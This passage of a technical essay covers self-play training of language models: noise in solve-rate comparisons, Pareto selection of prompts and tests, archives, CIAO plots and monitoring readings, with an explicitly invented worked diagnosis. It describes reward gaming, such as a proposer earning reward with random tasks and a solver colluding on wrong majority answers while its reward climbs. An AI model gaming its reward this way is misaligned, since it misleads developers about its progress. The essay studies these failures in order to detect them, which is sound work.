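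Distinctions in the other direction, which point to forgetting, are more interesting. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' four students would be a better population because they trained separately and had different strengths. Different prompts or base models might also work.

#### Chance looks like a distinction

In the numbers game, a given pair always gets the same result, but a language model's answers vary between attempts, so comparisons have to use estimated solve rates. With eight attempts at a task whose true solve rate is 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and two equally good checkpoints will get different scores in about 80% of comparisons. Nearly every task of medium difficulty would then seem to separate some pair of checkpoints.

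A proposer rewarded for tasks that distinguish between solvers could earn that reward without teaching the solver anything. For example, if a program returns one of two values at random, every solver has a solve rate near one half, and chance alone keeps producing apparent differences between them.

Noise also hides real dominance. Suppose one solver has a solve rate of 0.7 on every task and another has a solve rate of 0.5. With eight attempts per task, the better solver scores at least as high as the other on any one task 86% of the time, but on all of 20 independent tasks only about 5% of the time. An average over the same 20 tasks would almost always identify the better solver.

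A developer can require a larger gap before counting a distinction. For a gap of 20 points to equal two standard errors, each checkpoint needs about 50 attempts. Even then, ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so 1,000 tasks involve 45,000 comparisons. If the checkpoints were all identical, an error rate of 5% would still produce over 2,000 false differences. The developer should therefore retest a task before relying on a distinction that no other task supports. O'Reilly and colleagues note more generally that any ranking from coevolutionary encounters is a noisy estimate.

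#### What the comparisons cost

Testing 10 checkpoints on 1,000 tasks with eight attempts each takes 80,000 answers, as many as R-Zero uses to filter a round of questions. With 50 attempts each, it takes 500,000. If the number of solvers grows in proportion to the number of tasks, the number of answers grows with the square of the number of tasks. O'Reilly and colleagues describe this problem for any method that tests every participant against every other.

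An old checkpoint's solve rate on an old task doesn't change as long as the verifier stays the same, so reusing these results reduces the number of new answers needed. A new checkpoint needs 8,000 answers, and a new task needs 80. R-Zero's filter uses ten answers per question, so checking a proposed task for distinctions would take eight times as many.

De Jong and Pollack's bound allows the largest reduction in testing. Once a developer knows which distinctions exist among ten checkpoints, at most 90 of the 1,000 tasks are needed to preserve them. Retesting those 90 with eight attempts each takes only 720 answers. A simple way to choose the tasks, which COSA also uses, is to start with the one that makes the most distinctions, then repeatedly add the one that makes the most of those still missing. The resulting set is usually close to the smallest possible, but it is still affected by noise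 in the solve rates. It also leaves out mastered tasks, such as task 1 in the example, so the developer should add a sample of those.

#### When no one dominates anyone

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of tasks grows. Suppose two solvers each pass any given task independently with probability one half. The chance that the first passes every task the second passes is (3/4)ᵐ for m tasks, which is 32% for 4 tasks and 0.3% for 20. With 1,000 tasks, almost every solver is undominated, including a solver that passes only a single task, if the others all fail that task.

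The correlation between real solvers' results helps somewhat, but LAPCA's overcrowded layers suggest that the problem is serious even with five abilities. The natural response is to group the tasks by skill before comparing solvers. A developer could combine several hundred algebra problems into one score and several hundred geometry problems into another, which also averages out much of the noise. But someone has to choose the groups, and a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another ability in the same group. COSA finds its groups automatically, but from results without noise.

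### Prompts and unit tests

Pareto selection does already work for language models in a setting that avoids most of these difficulties. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves a model's *prompts* and leaves its weights alone. It keeps a collection of candidate prompts and their scores on a fixed set of tasks, then repeats these steps:

1. For each task, find the prompts with the highest score.
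2. Set aside prompts that aren't the best on any task, and any that another prompt dominates.
3. Choose one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that are best on many tasks.
4. Have a language model read a record of what happened when the system used that prompt, and write a revised version.
5. Add the revision to the collection if it does better on a small batch of tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues found that this worked better than always revising the prompt with the highest average score, which tended to stop finding improvements. A prompt that solves one unusual task may contain an idea that the highest-scoring prompt lacks, and this method gives that prompt a chance to be revised too.

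GEPA keeps a population of prompts, which is easy because prompts are short texts. Its tasks and scores come from outside, so there is no proposer to exploit the selection rule. That rule differs slightly from plain dominance, because GEPA only revises prompts that score best on at least one task. Suppose three prompts score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.8) on two tasks. None dominates another, but GEPA wouldn't choose the third for revision because it is never the best on a task, even though it has the highest average. A prompt that is best on one task by luck can also remain a candidate. For a training loop, the main limitation is that GEPA selects among solvers and doesn't select or write tasks.

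Unit tests come closer to the other half of the idea. When a model writes 16 programs for one problem, those programs already form a population. Most of them give the same result each time they run on a test, and running them takes very little compute, so neither noise nor compute is much of a problem. Huang and colleagues' ACE already favors test inputs on which some programs fail and others succeed. A test that 8 of 16 programs pass separates 64 pairs of programs, while a test that 15 pass separates only 15.

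A test that splits the programs evenly is of little use if another test splits them the same way. Ten tests with an empty list could all catch the same eight programs and miss one that fails only on negative numbers. Choosing tests that separate programs the existing tests don't would favour a test with negative numbers, even if only one program failed it. The benefit depends on correct expected outputs, because a wrong test can also separate programs, by failing correct ones and passing incorrect ones.

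### Rewarding a proposer for new distinctions

No published work appears to train a language-model proposer to write tasks that make new distinctions between solvers, but two methods come close. *Beyond Uncertainty* rewards the challenger when several variants of the solver disagree on a question. Disagreement shows that the variants differ, but without an answer key it can't show which is better. Wang and colleagues' CURE trains a model to write tests that wrong programs fail and correct programs pass, which effectively rewards distinctions. However, its model writes tests for given problems, and ten tests that catch the same faulty program all earn credit for it.

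A reward for new distinctions would count only the pairs of solvers that a task separates and that no stored task separates in the same direction. In the example with A, B and C, a copy of task 2 would earn nothing. A task that only C passes would earn two points, because it shows that C can do something A and B can't. The archive would then contain every possible distinction among the three solvers, and the proposer couldn't earn anything more until a solver changed. This is loss of gradient on the proposer's side, and a better proposer would reach it sooner.

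The older experiments give further reasons for caution. De Jong and Pollack tried rewarding tests more for distinctions that few other tests made, which is about the closest their work comes to such a reward. This didn't prevent overspecialisation on the five-number game. De Jong scored candidates partly on rare distinctions when generating new ones for IPCA, but performance quickly got worse when he switched off the archive. Most mutations were harmful in both games, which is less true of gradient training, so a language model might do better. Still, a reward for distinctions wasn't enough in these experiments, and progress came from rules about what to keep.

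A mixed reward may be more promising. Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, compared four ways of scoring on a problem small enough to test every solution on every case, so they knew each solution's true quality. Their results favoured combining the average score with a measure of informativeness, which rewards the distinctions that results reveal. A proposer could similarly receive most of its reward for difficulty and a bonus for distinctions that survive a retest. A developer could also try the idea without changing any reward, by choosing one replay set from stored tasks by distinctions and another of the same size at random, then comparing how many old skills the solver keeps with each set.

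## Telling progress from failure in a running loop

Comparing two replay sets, or any two versions of a loop, requires a measure of progress. The training reward is a poor measure when both sides are changing because, like the scores in the numbers game, it shows only how the two sides compare with each other.

Rewards in language-model training have been misleading in both directions. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the solver practised for ten steps on each batch of questions, and its reward dropped sharply at steps 11, 21 and 31 because each new batch was harder than the last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the solver trained on the majority vote among its own answers. This at first matched or beat training on the true answers, but then the reward kept climbing while both its accuracy and the solver's benchmark scores fell.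 The same decline happened with every setting the researchers tried. That experiment had no proposer, so a solver that supplies its own answers is enough to make the reward misleading.

### Better against which opponents?

*Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) introduced the distinction between local, historical and global progress that Simione and Nolfi applied to their robots. Progress is local if a newer candidate does better than its ancestors against current opponents, historical if it does better against all the opponents the run has produced so far, and global if it does better against all possible opponents.

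Suppose an older and a newer solver have these solve rates:

| Tasks | Older solver | Newer solver |
|---|---|---|
| From the current round | 50% | 65% |
| From all rounds so far | 80% | 70% |
| From outside the run | 40% | 40% |

The newer solver has made local progress, because it does better on current tasks, but it has regressed historically, because it does worse on earlier ones. Its results on the outside tasks show no sign of global progress. Training on current tasks rewards only local progress. Adding an archive of earlier tasks can reward historical progress too, but no algorithm can reward global progress directly, because that would require training on every possible task.

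Miconi argues that researchers often mistake historical progress (against past opponents) for global progress (against opponents in general), which amounts to using the training set as a test set. Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), compares a perfect record against past opponents to a classifier that sorts all its own training examples correctly. Such a record is still some evidence of global progress, because if the first champion beats nobody and the last beats everybody, the last is probably better in general too. But the thesis describes a proof by Ficici that when candidates compete on average score, as language models usually do, even perfect historical progress can lead away from the best candidate.

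*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* recommends using opponents from independent runs, which give a better estimate of global progress. A developer could test a solver on tasks from another run's proposer. But if both runs started from the same base model, their proposers may neglect the same skills, so the test should also include tasks from other sources.

### Current individuals against ancestral opponents

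In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced the "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents" (CIAO) plot to check for historical progress. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell, and the cells form a triangle. Nolfi and Floreano's square grid adds the games against opponents from later generations.

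If progress is steady, the plot's shading should change smoothly, because the older an opponent is, the more easily a current individual beats it. If the population cycles regularly, the plot should have diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents, loses to somewhat older ones, and beats still older ones again.

Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published examples, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 were an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. They then evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, where cycling is expected. With a simple encoding of the players, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and diagonal bands appeared after they blurred the image. But irregular cycling and random drift both produced tartan, so a tartan plot can't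 establish that a run is cycling.

They recommend adding evidence specific to the problem. In their simplest experiment, they marked every generation in which one side's best player chose paper, or the other side's best player chose rock, more than 66% of the time. The marks formed a regular sequence. When training a language model, a developer could similarly mark the rounds in which graph problems make up more than a third of the tasks.

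These grids quickly come to need a lot of computation, but they don't have to include every generation. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used about every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of contests to a hundredth and made long-term trends easier to see. They looked for individuals that lost to an opponent their ancestor had beaten, which means the lineage has lost an ability.

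Bader-Natal and Pollack describe two other precautions in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*. The first is to compare two cells only if they share a candidate or a test. The second is to average the results of all candidates against all tests, because a grid of only each generation's best individuals can miss common failures, such as loss of gradient. With language models, the second precaution is a reason to save a random sample of each round's tasks instead of the tasks that earned the proposer the most reward.

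### Five solvers on five sets of questions

Li and colleagues made such a grid for R-Diverse, their version of R-Zero with a long-term memory of past questions. They took 200 questions from the proposer in each of five rounds, used GPT-4o's answers as the key, and tested the base model and all five later solvers on every set. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Questions from | Base model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
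|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | **47.5** | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | **50.5** | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | **49.5** | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | **48.0** | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | **47.0** | 50.5 |

*Along a row*, the questions stay the same and the solver changes, so a lasting fall in score would suggest forgetting. No row shows one. Scores drop in five of the 25 steps from one solver to the next, by at most 1.5 points, or three questions, and every row rises by 10 to 13 points from the base model to the last solver.

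*Down a column*, the solver stays the same and the questions change. Pass rates fall at 22 of 24 steps, so the questions got harder. But in Fan and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero, the fourth batch was easier than the third for every solver.

The bold diagonal shows how each question set was answered by the solver that the proposer was training against when it wrote the set. These scores stay between 47.0% and 50.5%, close to the proposer's target of 50%. They can't be used to measure progress, because both the solver and the questions change from one cell to the next. They are also an imperfect check on calibration, because the proposer is rewarded when about half of the solver's answers agree with each other, whereas the table counts answers that match GPT-4o's. If the solver kept agreeing on wrong answers, its agreement could stay at 50% while the diagonal fell to 20%.

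The cells to the left of the diagonal show how solvers did on questions written after their own training. On the fifth set, the pass rate rose from 39.0% for the base model to 47.0% for solver 4, before any solver had trained on that set. This is better evidence of general improvement than a gain on old questions, though all the questions come from one run. GPT-4o also judged more than half of R-Diverse's new questions to be duplicates of earlier ones, so they weren't entirely unfamiliar.

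### How much of the table is noise

Li and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough calculation is easy. With n questions and a pass rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions and a pass rate of one half. All five diagonal values are therefore within one standard error of 50%. The difference between two independent pass rates has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the changes between neighbouring cells mean little by themselves.

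The larger patterns are more reliable. Averaged over all six solvers, the pass rate falls from 56% on the first set to 43% on the fifth, a drop of more than twice the standard error. But the six solvers' results aren't independent evidence of this drop, because all six answered the same questions, and one unusually hard sample of questions would lower every solver's pass rate.

Comparisons along a row can be more precise because both solvers attempt the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the older solver passes and c the number that only the newer one passes. The change in pass rate is (c − b)/n, and if the change is small its standard error is about

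√(b + c)/n.

If two solvers with pass rates near 50% answer the same 200 questions and disagree on 40, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is about 3.2 points, compared with 5 if they had answered separate sets. Pairing is more precise because neither solver can get an easier set of questions than the other. It also reveals losses that the overall pass rate doesn't show. A solver that gains 30 questions and loses 20 appears only to have improved by 5 points.

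Pairing can't remove the randomness in the solver's sampled answers. If the solver had exactly a 50% chance on every question, as R-Zero's reward encourages, two tests of the same solver would disagree on about 100 of the 200 questions, and the standard error would be back at 5 points. Making eight attempts per question would reduce it to 1.8 points. All the pass rates in the table are multiples of 0.5, which is what a single attempt per question would give, so the whole table probably took about 6,000 answers. Eight attempts per question would take 48,000, still fewer than R-Zero uses to filter one round of questions.

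### Six readings to take during training

A grid needs several saved solvers, so it is most useful after a few rounds. Six other readings can be taken more often.

- **The gap between reward and grounded accuracy.** On a sample of current tasks, compare the solver's average reward with its accuracy according to a source outside the loop, such as people or a program. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a leaky gate, this gap widened at a lower leak rate than the one at which test scores collapsed.
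- **The share of tasks with mixed outcomes.** GRPO learns only from tasks on which some attempts pass and others fail. In *WIST* (2026), one model writes questions about web pages and then answers them without seeing the pages. If the results on all the valid questions about a page show no variation, the questions are usually too easy, too hard or unreliable. Counting tasks that always pass separately from those that always fail helps to narrow down the cause.
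- **The share of tasks that the gate admits.** This can fall because the proposer is writing more broken tasks or because it has run out of suitable ones, so the reasons for rejection should be recorded too.
- **Repetition against the archive.** The similarity measure should differ from the one in the proposer's reward, which the proposer may have learned to satisfy. New tasks should also be compared with a sample of fixed size. A growing archive is more likely to contain a close match even if the proposer hasn't changed.
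- **Verifier error on a fixed labelled set.** Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections need separate counts, at several levels of difficulty. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty. If a verifier is wrong on 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, its overall error rises from 10% to 25% when the share of hard tasks grows from 20% to 80%, although the verifier itself is no worse.
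- **A held-out test in the training domain.** The questions should never enter training, and the developer shouldn't use them to choose checkpoints. The domain matters because a broad average hid the collapse in Pu and colleagues' runs.

The randomness of the solver's answers could be a seventh reading, but it is hard to interpret. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, this randomness fell faster under majority voting than under training on true answers, even while the solver was still improving.

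### What each failure does to the readings

| | Gap between reward and accuracy | Mixed outcomes | Admitted by the gate | Repetition | Verifier error | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress | Small | Steady | Steady | Low | Steady | Rises |
| Loss of gradient | Small | Fall towards zero | Steady | Varies | Steady | Flat |
| Collusion on wrong answers | Widens | Fall | Steady | Varies | Rises | Falls |
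| Drift to trivial tasks | Small | Fall | Steady or rising | Rises | Steady | Flat |
| Faulty gate | Widens if the reward is intrinsic | Fall | Varies | Varies | Steady at first | Falls |
| Shortage of new tasks | Small | Fall | Falls | Rises | Steady | Flat |
| Overspecialisation | Small | Steady | Steady | Rises | Steady | Rises only on practised skills |
| Forgetting | Small | Steady | Steady | Low | Steady | Falls on neglected skills |
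| Cycling | Small | Steady or swinging | Steady | Rises | Steady | Swings without lasting gain |

The entries are typical patterns, and two failures at once can make them harder to recognize. No experiment has recorded all six readings. Parts of the rows on collusion, trivial tasks, faulty gates and task shortages come from language-model training, whereas the cycling row is mostly an extrapolation from robots and simple games. That row also assumes a fixed verifier. If the verifier itself forgets, its error will swing too.

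The problems in the last three rows are easy to miss with an overall test score. Detecting them requires a separate score for each skill or a grid like Li and colleagues'.

Collusion on wrong answers has the clearest pattern, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows an example of the solver's side of it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own majority answers to problems from the 2025 AIME. Almost all of those answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with them rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

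### A worked diagnosis

The readings below are invented. Two loops, A and B, train on mathematics questions with a majority vote as the verifier. The gate checks only that a question is well formed. Both loops start from the same place, and after five rounds both have an average reward of 0.94.

| Invented reading | Both, round 1 | A, round 5 | B, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
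| Accuracy on 200 current tasks that people have solved | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Tasks with mixed outcomes | 88% | 30% | 30% |
| Proposals admitted by the gate | 45% | 44% | 46% |
| Tasks with a close match in the archive | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| Majority answer wrong on the labelled set | 30% | 47% | 24% |
| Held-out test, 500 questions | 62% | 51% | 71% |

The reward and the share of mixed outcomes are the same in both loops, but the gap between reward and accuracy distinguishes collusion from mastery. It has grown from 0.07 to 0.53 in A and shrunk to 0.03 in B. Harder questions probably don't explain the fall in A's accuracy, because they would normally make the solver's answers agree less, and here the answers agree much more.

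The results on the fixed sets show that A is colluding on wrong answers. Its solver has lost 11 points on the held-out test, about 3.5 standard errors even without pairing, and its majority answers are wrong more often on the same labelled questions. B's solver has gained 9 points on the held-out test, so it has learned something that carries over to other questions. If B's test score had stayed at 62%, the small gap would have been equally consistent with a drift to trivial tasks, such as the programs in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' single model.

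B should now get harder tasks, since it learns nothing from 70% of its current ones. Harder tasks would probably make A worse, even though it has the same low share of mixed outcomes, because majority votes are less reliable on hard questions. The gate could also explain the change, so the people who solved the 200 tasks should also count those without a definite answer. If they found 5% in both rounds, that would be too few to explain the change, and the developer should first fix the answers that the solver trains on.

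*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports this choice. It identifies wrong majority answers as the main cause of collapse and tests which tasks are most worth labelling. The best results came from labelling the tasks where the true answer would change the attempts' advantages most. Training still collapsed when the researchers chose tasks at random or by how the responses were distributed. But their best version used the true answers to select tasks, so it shows what ideal labelling could achieve rather than what a developer can expect.

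Correct labels alone won't fix A in its current state, because GRPO gets no training signal from a task where every attempt gives the same wrong answer. The developer of A should go back to a checkpoint from before the gap widened, when most tasks still had mixed outcomes, and replace the majority answers with checked ones on as many of those tasks as possible. For the next round, the developer should leave the proposer's reward and the gate unchanged, so that any change in the gap or the held-out score can be traced to the new labels.
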